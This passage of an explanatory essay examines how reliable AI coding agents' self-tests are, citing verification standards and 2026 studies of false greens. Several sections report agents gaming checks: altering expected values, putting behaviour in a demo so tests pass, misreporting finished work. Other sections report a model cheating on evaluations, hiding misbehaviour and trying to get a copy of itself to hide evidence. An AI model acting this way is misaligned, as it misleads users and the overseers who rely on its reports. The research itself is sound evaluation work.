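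The paper started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than their method. They called the problem too small and the testing inadequate. In their own study, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

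Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They wrote that a voting system breaks down when programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are quite different, so counting identical faults cannot settle the matter. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA project with 20 programs from four universities did test this and also rejected independence, and one of the critics belonged to that project. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the critics, as quoted there, had no statistical test of independence of their own.

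Using several programs still improved average reliability in the experiment. Systems that took the majority of three programs failed about 4 times in 100,000 on average, compared with about 70 times for single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues stress in their 2001 review that these are averages, and some of the three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs. The programs were also written by students and were under about 1,000 lines long. According to the same review, later controlled experiments gave similar results, with several versions more reliable on average than one.

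Knight and Leveson remark briefly in their reply that if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who write the test data are likely to make it too. This is relevant to self-tests because an agent that tests its own work writes both the program and the test data. They cite a study of eight programs, by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was not likely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

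### Three kinds of dependence

The errors discussed so far are honest mistakes. A checker that has misread the task in the same way as the author will miss the error however carefully it checks. Telling the payment agent to be more careful would not have helped much, because it had diagnosed the timeout as the whole problem. It needed new information, or a check that did not start from that diagnosis.

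A checker that understands the task may still be biased toward approving its own work, for example by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated problem. Researchers have measured this bias in language models by having them judge their own output alongside that of others. A fresh reviewer may help even without new information, because the evidence is already there and only the judgment has to change.

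The agent may also control the check, including the code that runs the tests and reports the result. It may delete a failing test because it sincerely believes the test is out of date. If the agent can make the check pass whatever the change, a wrong change is as likely to pass as a correct one. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then one, and a pass adds no evidence beyond the agent's own claim that the change is correct. Only permissions that the agent cannot change can prevent this, and even then, tests that the agent wrote may repeat its misreading of the task.

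IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, addresses similar problems among people by dividing independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers cannot stop the review by cutting its budget. The first part is mainly meant to keep reviewers from sharing the developers' misreadings, and the other two to keep developers from controlling the review.

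DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for certifying airborne software, defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. In verification, this means that someone other than an item's developer checks it, or a tool does an equivalent job. More of the guidance's objectives require independence as the possible consequences of a failure become more serious. Under the guidance, the person who writes test cases from the detailed requirements should also not be the one who wrote the code from them. An agent that tests its own patch does what this rule is meant to prevent. Using two sessions of one model would nominally separate the responsibilities, but both sessions might well misread the requirements in the same way.

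The standards are more cautious about diversity of method. Littlewood and colleagues report that the 1992 edition of the aviation guidelines did not require it, and a company that wanted credit for it had to demonstrate the benefit. Airbus used diverse software on several aircraft, but their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context involves the same trade-off, because it lacks anything useful the agent learned about why the system behaves as it does.

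### What a proof adds

A formal proof can cover every input at once. A programmer writes a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the code always meets it. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of the proof, will reject a proof with a gap. For the specified property, this removes the limit that Dijkstra described. It also makes the agent's bias toward its own work harmless, since the agent's opinion of its proof has no effect on whether the proof assistant accepts it.

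A proof covers only the behaviour that its specification describes. A proof that every completed refund job pays the customer exactly once would still hold if the scheduler stopped the jobs after ten seconds, before they finished. The specification can also be wrong. If an agent writes it, the misreading about delivery fees ends up in the theorem instead of the test. Even with a correct specification, the mathematics may not match the real machine. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned in 1977 that he had only proved a piece of code correct, not tried it (quoted in a University of Washington lecture on testing, 2014).

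Much can go wrong in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover, as a compiler called Axon shows. A coding agent wrote Axon under human supervision, along with proofs that it preserves a program's meaning when translating it into processor instructions. The proofs use a mathematical model of the processor and don't cover the printer, the part of the compiler that writes the instructions out as text. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) used a system that generated short random sequences of instructions, ran each in the model and on a real processor, and compared the results. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect.

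Five repairs removed all the mismatches, and the next 4,600 sequences ran without one. Three repairs changed the printer, one changed the model, and one changed both. The printer had been sending the results of certain instructions to a fixed place in the processor, regardless of the place the program named. The model had been putting negative decimal numbers in the wrong order. The 82% rate comes from artificial sequences designed to reach awkward cases, so it does not mean that Axon mistranslated four in five ordinary programs. The proofs were valid even before the repairs, because they were about the model.

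Rinard's system, Axon, contains a checker that rejects unsound attempts to make a program faster, and the repair agents were free to change it. In the first round of tests on this part of the system, seven of the 13 repairs changed the checker, in several cases because it had been rejecting valid work. Each time, the agent also had to repair the proof that the checker never accepts an unsound result. This limited how far agents could loosen the checker, whereas they can loosen an ordinary test until it is useless.

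That protection depends on the statements at the top of the proof staying fixed. The repair for decimal numbers restated an axiom, an assumption that the proof assistant takes as true without proof. Rinard examined the repairs and found no sign that the agent had tailored them to the tests, and runs on the real processor supported the new version. The proof assistant could not have checked whether the new axiom was correct. When an agent edits an axiom or the statement of a theorem, someone else has to read the change, even if every proof still passes.

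## Agents' own tests scored against hidden tests

Researchers measure how often wrong changes pass an agent's own tests by letting the agent write and run its own tests, then scoring the finished code with hidden tests. If the agent's last self-test passes but the hidden tests fail, the self-test result is called a false green.

### Ten agents, 73 features and no feedback

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with software features that grow in stages. It took 73 features from the histories of 53 projects in four programming languages and divided each into two to ten stages, 263 stages in all. In the paper's example, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets the user supply files.

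At each stage the agent received a description of the required behaviour and the exact names, inputs and error messages the code had to use. It then had up to four hours to edit the code and run any checks it chose. Hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests scored the stage, but the agent was not told the result. The next stage began in the same session with the code the agent had left, so a mistake stayed in the program until the agent found it.

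Ten agents, nine running in Claude Code and one in Codex, worked through all 263 stages. They passed 62.7% of the first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. For the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and one agent used an unreleased Tencent model, though that agent did not come first.

Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of the failures in later stages at least partly to an error from an earlier stage. Agents passed a stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Some features are harder than others at every stage, which could explain part of this gap, but the gap was nearly as wide (72.6% against 29.0%) among agents at the same stage of the same feature.

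A pass on the agents' own tests was only a weak sign that the code would pass the hidden tests. The last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

### What a green self-test was worth

By Bayes' rule, dividing the odds that the code is right after a green result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio of the self-test. If passing the hidden fail-to-pass tests counts as being right, the pooled figures give:

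- odds before: 0.504 ÷ 0.496 = 1.016
- odds after green: 0.527 ÷ 0.473 = 1.114
- likelihood ratio: 1.114 ÷ 1.016 ≈ 1.1

Counting by stage leads to the same conclusion. Ten agents and 263 stages give 2,630 results, and in about 1,941 of them the agent's last self-test passed. It passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of those that failed, a ratio of about 1.1. The agents' real self-tests were therefore weaker evidence than even the invented weak suite for the payment service, whose ratio was 1.4.

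A failing self-test was also weak evidence. Of the 367 stages that ended on one, 45.2% passed the hidden tests, a ratio of about 0.8. In the remaining roughly 320 stages, the agent had run no test at the end or the result was unclear.

Wang and colleagues describe the self-test as least reliable just after a failed stage. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and still ended green, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. The share of false greens does rise steeply, but the likelihood ratio hardly changes:

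| Previous stage | Stages that pass | Stages that pass after a green self-test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.05 |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.11 |

The self-tests were about equally uninformative in both cases. The code was much more likely to be wrong after a failed stage, and passing the self-tests barely reduced that likelihood. A user who reads "all tests pass" can't tell which row of the table applies, and usually the agent can't either.

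Stronger agents' tests were not more informative either. The ratio is between about 1.0 and 1.3 for each of the ten agents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of the stages it ended on green and 68.1% of those it ended on red. Its green results were right more often than other agents' because it wrote correct code more often.

Testing could improve an agent's code a great deal and still leave a final pass almost useless for telling good changes from bad ones. An agent usually edits until its tests pass, and these ratios use only the last result. If an earlier run exposed a mistake and the agent fixed it, the benefit is already part of the 50.4%.

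### Errors nobody pointed out

The agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so agents could often fix these mistakes once they noticed them. But they had no particular reason to look for them, and Claude Opus 5.5 spent about the same share of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage (15.0%) as after a passed one (15.3%).

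These figures depend on labels that three language models gave to records of the agents' work. One researcher labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them in 56 of 60 stages on whether the agent had noticed an earlier failure.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found much the same pattern even without long sessions, in which an agent might lose track of what it did hours before or become attached to it. The study gave ten agents chains of 20 requests and began a fresh conversation for each request, on the code that the previous one had left. Requests on a broken program failed about twice as often as requests on a sound one, and the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent in a fresh context isn't attached to the old code, but it also has no reason to suspect it, so it tests only the current request.

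Agents also dismissed failures that their tests reported. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed before it. An agent can check such a claim by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage to see whether it fails there too. Wang and colleagues found that agents ran this check in only 23 of the 321 cases.

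Many of the dismissals may have been correct, since 45.2% of the red stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. But in most cases the agent was guessing. If a refund test had failed after the payment agent changed the timeout, rerunning it with the old two-second setting would have shown whether the change caused the failure.

### The same mistake in the code and the test

Testing more of the requirements helped somewhat, but changes still often failed the hidden tests even when the agent had checked every requirement. In 68.4% of stages the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, and 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. When the checks covered only some of the criteria, 42.1% passed.

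Part of the reason is that the agent was building on broken code. But in 239 stages it started from sound code, tested every criterion and passed its own tests, yet still failed the hidden ones. About a quarter of these failures came from a case the agent had missed. More than half came from faulty logic or a misread specification, where a test can cover the right requirement but expect the wrong result.

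In 228 stages, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, most often because a function or type was missing or had the wrong form. About three quarters of the missing names were in a specification that the agent had already received. The agent's own tests are unlikely to catch a misnamed function, because they call it by the name the agent gave it.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) looks more closely at how such errors get through. Its 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. These programs can run without error and still produce plausible but wrong numbers. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses, with tools for running and revising their code. The researchers then compared the submitted programs'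 output with that of reference programs.

Being able to run code helped some of the models. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 32.9% of the tasks when it had to answer in a single response, and 65.9% in the simpler of the two harnesses. That harness, much like a Stop hook, accepted a submission only if the agent had run some code and the latest run had ended with exit code 0. All 501 submissions met this condition, but 146 (29%) were wrong.

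The other harness produced 103 wrong submissions. Hamdi and colleagues had language models sort all 249 by what had gone wrong with the agent's checks, using definitions that the researchers had developed from reading the records. One submission could have several weaknesses:

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube lined up with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
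| They tested only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its formulas were right |
| The expected values shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in both |
| The agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
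| The agent edited the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula and submitted it untested |
| They allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna accepted errors larger than the movement it was measuring, so a result of zero would have passed |

The shared error in the third row, which Hamdi and colleagues found in 71 submissions, is the same kind of mistake as the one with the delivery fee. For example, Kimi K3 had a task about hardening, in which a metal becomes more difficult to deform after it has been permanently stretched. The model misinterpreted one of the numbers that describe the metal, and used the same misinterpretation to write the program and to calculate the expected stresses for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five checks against the reference.

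The exit-code rule can miss untested edits. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in the harness that applied the rule, which checked whether the last run had succeeded but not whether the agent was submitting the code it had run. A Stop hook avoids this problem if it runs the tests itself when the agent finishes.

The study does not measure how often a submission that passes the agent's own checks is wrong, because the researchers did not examine the checks behind the correct submissions. Those checks may also have had narrow tests and general properties. The three judging models gave identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

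Models that were good at writing programs were not always good at testing them. In a separate exercise, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write tests that should accept a correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most programs correctly (87.1% in a single response), but only 49.9% of its tests met both requirements. GPT-6 Astra wrote 82.4% of the programs correctly, and 82.6% of its tests met both requirements.

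### Tests that confirm a chosen answer

Even when an agent's tests expect the right results, they can miss its mistake because the mistake does not affect the examples it picked. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents write a verifier for each task, a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The agent could try the verifier on sample solutions of its own. The benchmark then ran the verifiers on hidden solutions, 4,993 in total across 222 tasks.

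Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the analysed records of nine models, about nine in ten rejections of valid solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, and so would score perfectly if tested only on invalid solutions.

One task involved a bug in Django, a Python web framework. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the task did not rule out such edits and the real fix makes one. To test the verifier, the agent made up a good patch, which edited `query.py`, and a bad one. It fixed several technical faults until the verifier accepted the good patch and rejected the bad one. The agent then submitted the verifier, which rejected all four valid solutions in the hidden set.

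Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirms that its program handles a chosen example but doesn't check whether the program's other conditions follow from the task. More good patches to `query.py` would also have passed. Only an example that didn't come from the agent's own idea of the solution could have exposed the rule about `__init__.py`.

The verifier wrongly rejected good work, whereas most of the errors discussed so far let bad work through. But the agent had built the verifier itself, and its tests of the verifier were false greens in the usual sense, because they passed even though the verifier was faulty. The payment agent could have made the same mistake, since any number of slow test purchases would have confirmed its diagnosis without involving a refund.

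Yin and colleagues found that 16 verifiers wrongly rejected solutions because they enforced a condition that the task did not impose. Eight of the 16 had gone through confirmatory self-testing. For the other eight, the agent never got its verifier to accept a single sample solution, acknowledged this, and submitted the verifier anyway. The researchers picked these cases to explain particular failures, so the counts do not measure how common either problem is.

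### Why another study found more greens to be right

Self-tests come out better in Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored the patch at points along the way, to find out whether agents could save money by stopping sooner. For 893 runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, they looked at what the agent had tested when its tests first passed, and whether the patch at that moment would have passed the hidden tests:

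| What the agent had run | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that the hidden tests belong to | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests from the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

The average over all 893 runs is about 68%, well above the 52.7% that Wang and colleagues found. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, the share of all patches that are right regardless of self-test results. In three groups of tasks, between 66% and 75% of Qwen3.6-27B's final patches passed the hidden tests. With a base rate of 70%, passing a self-test with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the probability that a patch is right to 72%, the highest figure in the table. So these self-tests may be hardly more informative than those of the ten agents.

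The comparison is inexact because the figures for green tests describe patches partway through a run, while the base rate describes finished patches, including those from runs in which no project test ever passed. Yang and colleagues do not report how many patches were correct at a comparable point without a green result, which is needed to calculate a proper likelihood ratio.

The tasks also differ in size. According to Cuadron and Gupta, a reference patch in SWE-bench Verified has about 14 lines. The median stage in the study by Wang and colleagues changes 426 lines of program code and builds on earlier stages that may be broken. Where the previous stage had passed, 71.3% of their green stages were right, which is close to the results on SWE-bench Verified. Some SWE-bench solutions have also leaked into training data, which can raise the base rate without improving the agents' tests.

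The remaining difference is who wrote the tests. Yang and colleagues mostly counted runs of the project's existing tests. Human developers wrote these before the agent started work, so the tests don't depend on the agent's reading of the issue, and they are good at catching regressions. They are less useful for checking new behaviour, because SWE-bench hides the tests for the repair. Even so, success was more common when the agent ran the right test file than when it ran others (72% against 60%). Some of this gap may arise because the right file is easier to find on easy tasks.

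An agent's own script seems to be a weaker signal than the project's tests. Yang and colleagues stopped Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing check and submitted the patch it had at that point. In the simpler of their two harnesses, this lowered the share of tasks solved by at most 3.9 percentage points when only the project's tests counted as a check. The drop was 8.7 points when a script that ended without an error also counted.

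Agents did not stop on their own when a self-test first passed. In the same harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after that point, mostly to run further tests, write new scripts and tidy up. Of the runs that had a passing self-test, 25% to 34% had a wrong patch at that point, and only 2% to 6% had a wrong patch and later corrected it. In the second harness, the agent worked longer and changed its patch more often. Over 386 runs, the extra work corrected 24 wrong patches and broke three correct ones. Further checking after a passing self-test can therefore find errors, but most wrong patches stayed wrong.

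All eight models were open and ran with extended reasoning switched off where possible. The researchers' program recognised only standard test commands, but some models rarely used these and relied on scripts instead, so the results are weak evidence of how well those models check their work.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

All of these studies treat the hidden tests as correct. But a hidden test can contain a mistake or require behaviour that nobody told the agent about. The study would then count a correct self-test as a false green.

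The researchers found many such faults before they started their experiments. Wang and colleagues began with 100 candidate features. They removed five because the tests of the finished feature required unspecified behaviour and two for other defects, and further manual checks cut the set to 73. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of the 267 tasks they had collected from existing benchmarks. In 35 of the discarded tasks, the program that read the test output had counted skipped tests as passed. Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families compare each specification with its hidden tests, and rewrote the specification until all three models accepted it.

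Wang and colleagues also checked whether unfair hidden tests could explain their false greens. One of them examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every criterion and its tests had passed, looking at the first hidden expectation the code failed to meet. The researcher found a basis for all 60 expectations. A specification stated 34 of them outright, 12 followed from the specifications, and 14 followed from the project's existing code. Only one researcher made these judgments, and a user might find it harsh to hold an agent to a requirement that appears only in old code.

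Faulty hidden tests could make agents' self-tests look much less informative than they are. As a rough example, suppose that 60% of changes are correct and that the self-tests are as good as the strong suite for the payment service, which passes 95% of correct changes and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the hidden tests reject every wrong change and one correct change in five. Of every 100 changes, 48 pass the hidden tests and 52 fail, including 12 that are correct. The self-tests pass 95% of the first group and (12 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.10) ÷ 52 ≈ 30% of the second. The measured likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.2, while the true one is 9.5.

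Faulty hidden tests can therefore make good self-tests look mediocre. But in this example, they could not lower the ratio to 1.1 even if they rejected nearly every correct change, as long as their mistakes were independent of the agent's own test results. Hidden tests can also be too lenient and pass wrong code. In that case, some of the self-test passes that these studies count as right are also false.

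Errors in the scoring program can also distort results. Yang and colleagues found that theirs ignored edits the agent had already staged for commit, so some patches looked empty. Fixing this raised some models' success rates by up to seven points. It also removed most of the apparent benefit of reverting to the last patch that had passed a self-test.

The experiment also leaves out the person who asked for the change. In 43.5% of 8,728 coding sessions at Tencent, the user sent a follow-up message, which could have revealed a mistake. But about two thirds of the first follow-up messages added a constraint, clarified the request or asked for more functions. Much like the ten agents in the experiment, an agent that receives one of these messages has a new request to carry out and isn't told whether its last change worked.

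## When the agent works towards the check

In those experiments, the agents never learned the results of the tests that scored them. In ordinary work, an agent can often run the tests that decide whether it has finished, such as the script in a Stop hook. Running them helps the agent find missing behaviour, but it can also make them all pass without delivering what the user asked for.

Suppose the shop wants a refund module that both its website and its phone app can use. A module has nothing to click on, so the tests operate a sample page that should call it. If the agent writes the refund calculation into the sample page instead of the module, every test passes, but the phone app's developers receive a module that does nothing.

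### Eighteen attempts at one data table

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which agents did much the same thing. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of parts for web pages. Users can sort the table, select rows and change the width of columns. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and works with React, and the agents had to reproduce it for Angular. Both are frameworks for building web pages. The new version had to be a library, which is code that other programs can call. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out a single large demo. The agents could settle any question about how the table should behave by reading or running the original code.

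Both agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers had 222 browser tests that compare a rebuilt table with the original, and the original passes all of them. The tests operate a demo page that displays the table. Each agent attempted the task three times under each of three conditions:

- **Tests withheld:** the agent chose its own way of checking its work, and the researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
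- **Tests runnable, guarded instructions:** the agent could run the tests whenever it liked, but its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests runnable, looser instructions:** the warning was gone, and the agent was to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

An agent that ran the tests saw their names and which ones passed, but couldn't read their code.

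The researchers also examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column widths and keyboard navigation. They called a part dead if the library contained working code for it but the demo used its own copy. They called a part absent if the library had no such code, or only code that drew the controls.

| Tests | Agent | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts dead or absent in each run, out of 4 |
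|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Withheld | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Runnable, guarded | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Runnable, guarded | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Runnable, looser | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Runnable, looser | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that got between 33 and 74 behaviours wrong. They had checked their work with unit tests, which did not cover most of what happens when a user clicks or drags something. One agent considered testing in a browser, decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and missed 33 behaviours.

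With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but seven of them left parts of the library dead or missing. In the twelfth run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes with a sound library that scored 161, much like the libraries built without the tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests matters more than having them available, though only one run supports this.

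### Switching off the library

To confirm that the dead parts were unused, the researchers disabled them one at a time, a method called ablation. They replaced the code in each part with a function that does nothing, keeping the original name and inputs so the program would still compile, and then reran the relevant tests.

One of GPT-5.5's runs passed all 29 tests of column resizing, and still passed them all after the researchers disabled the library's resizing code. One of Claude's runs also passed all 29, but disabling the same part of its library made 12 tests fail. When the researchers disabled all 12 dead parts, no additional tests failed, while disabling each of three working parts for comparison caused failures.

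So the 29 passes were good evidence that the demo could resize columns, but no evidence that GPT-5.5's library could. Nobody could have learned this from the scores, since both runs passed all 222 tests.

Even the sound libraries were less complete when the agents could run the researchers' tests. Neither agent wrote any tests of its own in the 12 runs where those tests were available, whereas Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without them. Claude also left out the file needed to publish the library as a package, even though it spent longer on the runs with tests. Those runs took it 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes when the tests were withheld, and it ran the tests 35 to 114 times.

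The agents' stated plans suggest that the tests changed what they were trying to build. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Training that rewards passing tests might encourage this, but the experiment cannot show whether it did. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs with a demo. Ma and colleagues think this may be because the original code attaches navigation directly to page elements, whereas its sorting and selection hand over data that a demo could easily manage itself.

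### How much 18 runs can show

With the tests available, GPT-5.5 left parts dead or absent in five of six runs, and Claude did so in two of six. The split by instruction was the same, with five of these runs under the looser instructions and two under the guarded ones. If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 24% of the time. Parts within a run are not separate pieces of evidence, because an agent that moves sorting into the demo will probably move selection there too. The wider gap in the count of parts (16 of 24 for GPT-5.5 and four of 24 for Claude) is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-5.5 is worse.

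The runs that had no tests are also harder to compare with the others than they appear in the table. None of those six runs supplied a demo the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's code. This meant the agents had no opportunity to hide the behaviour in the demo. One of Claude's libraries also lacked code for arrow-key navigation, which would seem to count as an absent part under the rule for the other runs. The researchers' demos affected the scores as well. One GPT-5.5 run fell from 170 to 148 after the researchers removed behaviour they had accidentally supplied themselves.

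The ablations are strong evidence that agents can pass every test while the requested library goes unused. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that how often this happens is unknown, since they tested only one table and one coding tool. It may be less common in ordinary bug fixes, where the tests usually call the code the agent delivers.

### Honest checks, tampering and false reports

The agents did not interfere with the table tests, and each pass accurately recorded what the demo did. But if an agent alters a test, or finds the expected answers and copies them, the test may pass even when the behaviour it is supposed to check is wrong. An agent may also report success when no check supports the claim, for example by describing a test it never ran.

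The shop would need different protection against each. If the agent loosens the refund test until it accepts any amount, running an untouched copy of the test will expose the change. If the agent reports a test refund that it never made, the harness's record of commands will show that it didn't make one. Neither precaution helps when the agent has put the refund calculation in the sample page, because the test is untouched and did pass. To catch that, someone has to try the module from another program.

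One run combined these problems. GPT-5.5 reported at the end that it had built reusable table parts, sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed. The test count was correct at the time of the report (the run scored 221 when the researchers tested it), but the agent had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether it knew that its description was wrong.

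Researchers often use the term "reward hacking" for getting a good score without doing the intended task. Some apply it only to tampering, while others include cases where the agent passes tests it hasn't altered without doing what was asked, so rates from different studies may not measure the same behaviour.

### A model whose cheating spoiled the measurement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

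METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some runs the model had obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
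|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

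METR also observed the model concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was open enough for OpenAI to catch. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's note before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

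### How often models tamper with checks

Cheating can save an agent a lot of work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on software tasks that take many hours, reports that agents that tried to exploit the scoring processed 5% to 45% as much text as agents that did the same task honestly. At least one run tried an exploit on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned any credit.

How often agents misbehave also depends heavily on the situation. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, Anthropic says the model tried to get around safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, at a rate below 0.01% during monitored internal use. It says the model was trying to complete the user's task. Another Anthropic model cheated more than a third of the time in tests with impossible coding problems. Most everyday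 requests can be completed honestly, but the impossible problems could be passed only by cheating.

Models differ widely in how often they reward-hack, even on the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from 25 reward-hacking scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%.

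False reports are harder to count because someone has to compare what the agent claimed with what it did. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists cases in which the model invented input data or cited sources it had not consulted. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 gave a "surprising number" of confident answers when it was unsure. An overconfident answer could mislead a user who asks whether a repair worked, much as a false test report could.

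### Would better instructions help?

Microsoft's experiment tested an obvious remedy, guarded instructions that told the agent not to work for the score. With these instructions, Claude kept its library in use in all three runs. GPT-5.5 ran the tests in two of its three guarded runs and left three of the four parts unused both times.

Anthropic's tests of impossible tasks measured the effect of a warning against cheating. These are the rates from *Reward Hacking*:

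| Model and task | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The warning reduced cheating much more in the newer model, though that model still cheated on one coding problem in five. The older model cheated more often on the screen tasks with the warning than without it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, includes an earlier result that was just as mixed. The cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions, 70% when the model was told not to reward hack, and 95% when it was told to use only methods that the task's designer probably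 intended.

Newer training may help more than wording. OpenAI tested whether models overstep their authority on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Apollo, an outside evaluator, also found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. However, it warned, as quoted by Transformer, that these rates were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was more often aware that it was being tested.

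### Would hidden acceptance tests help?

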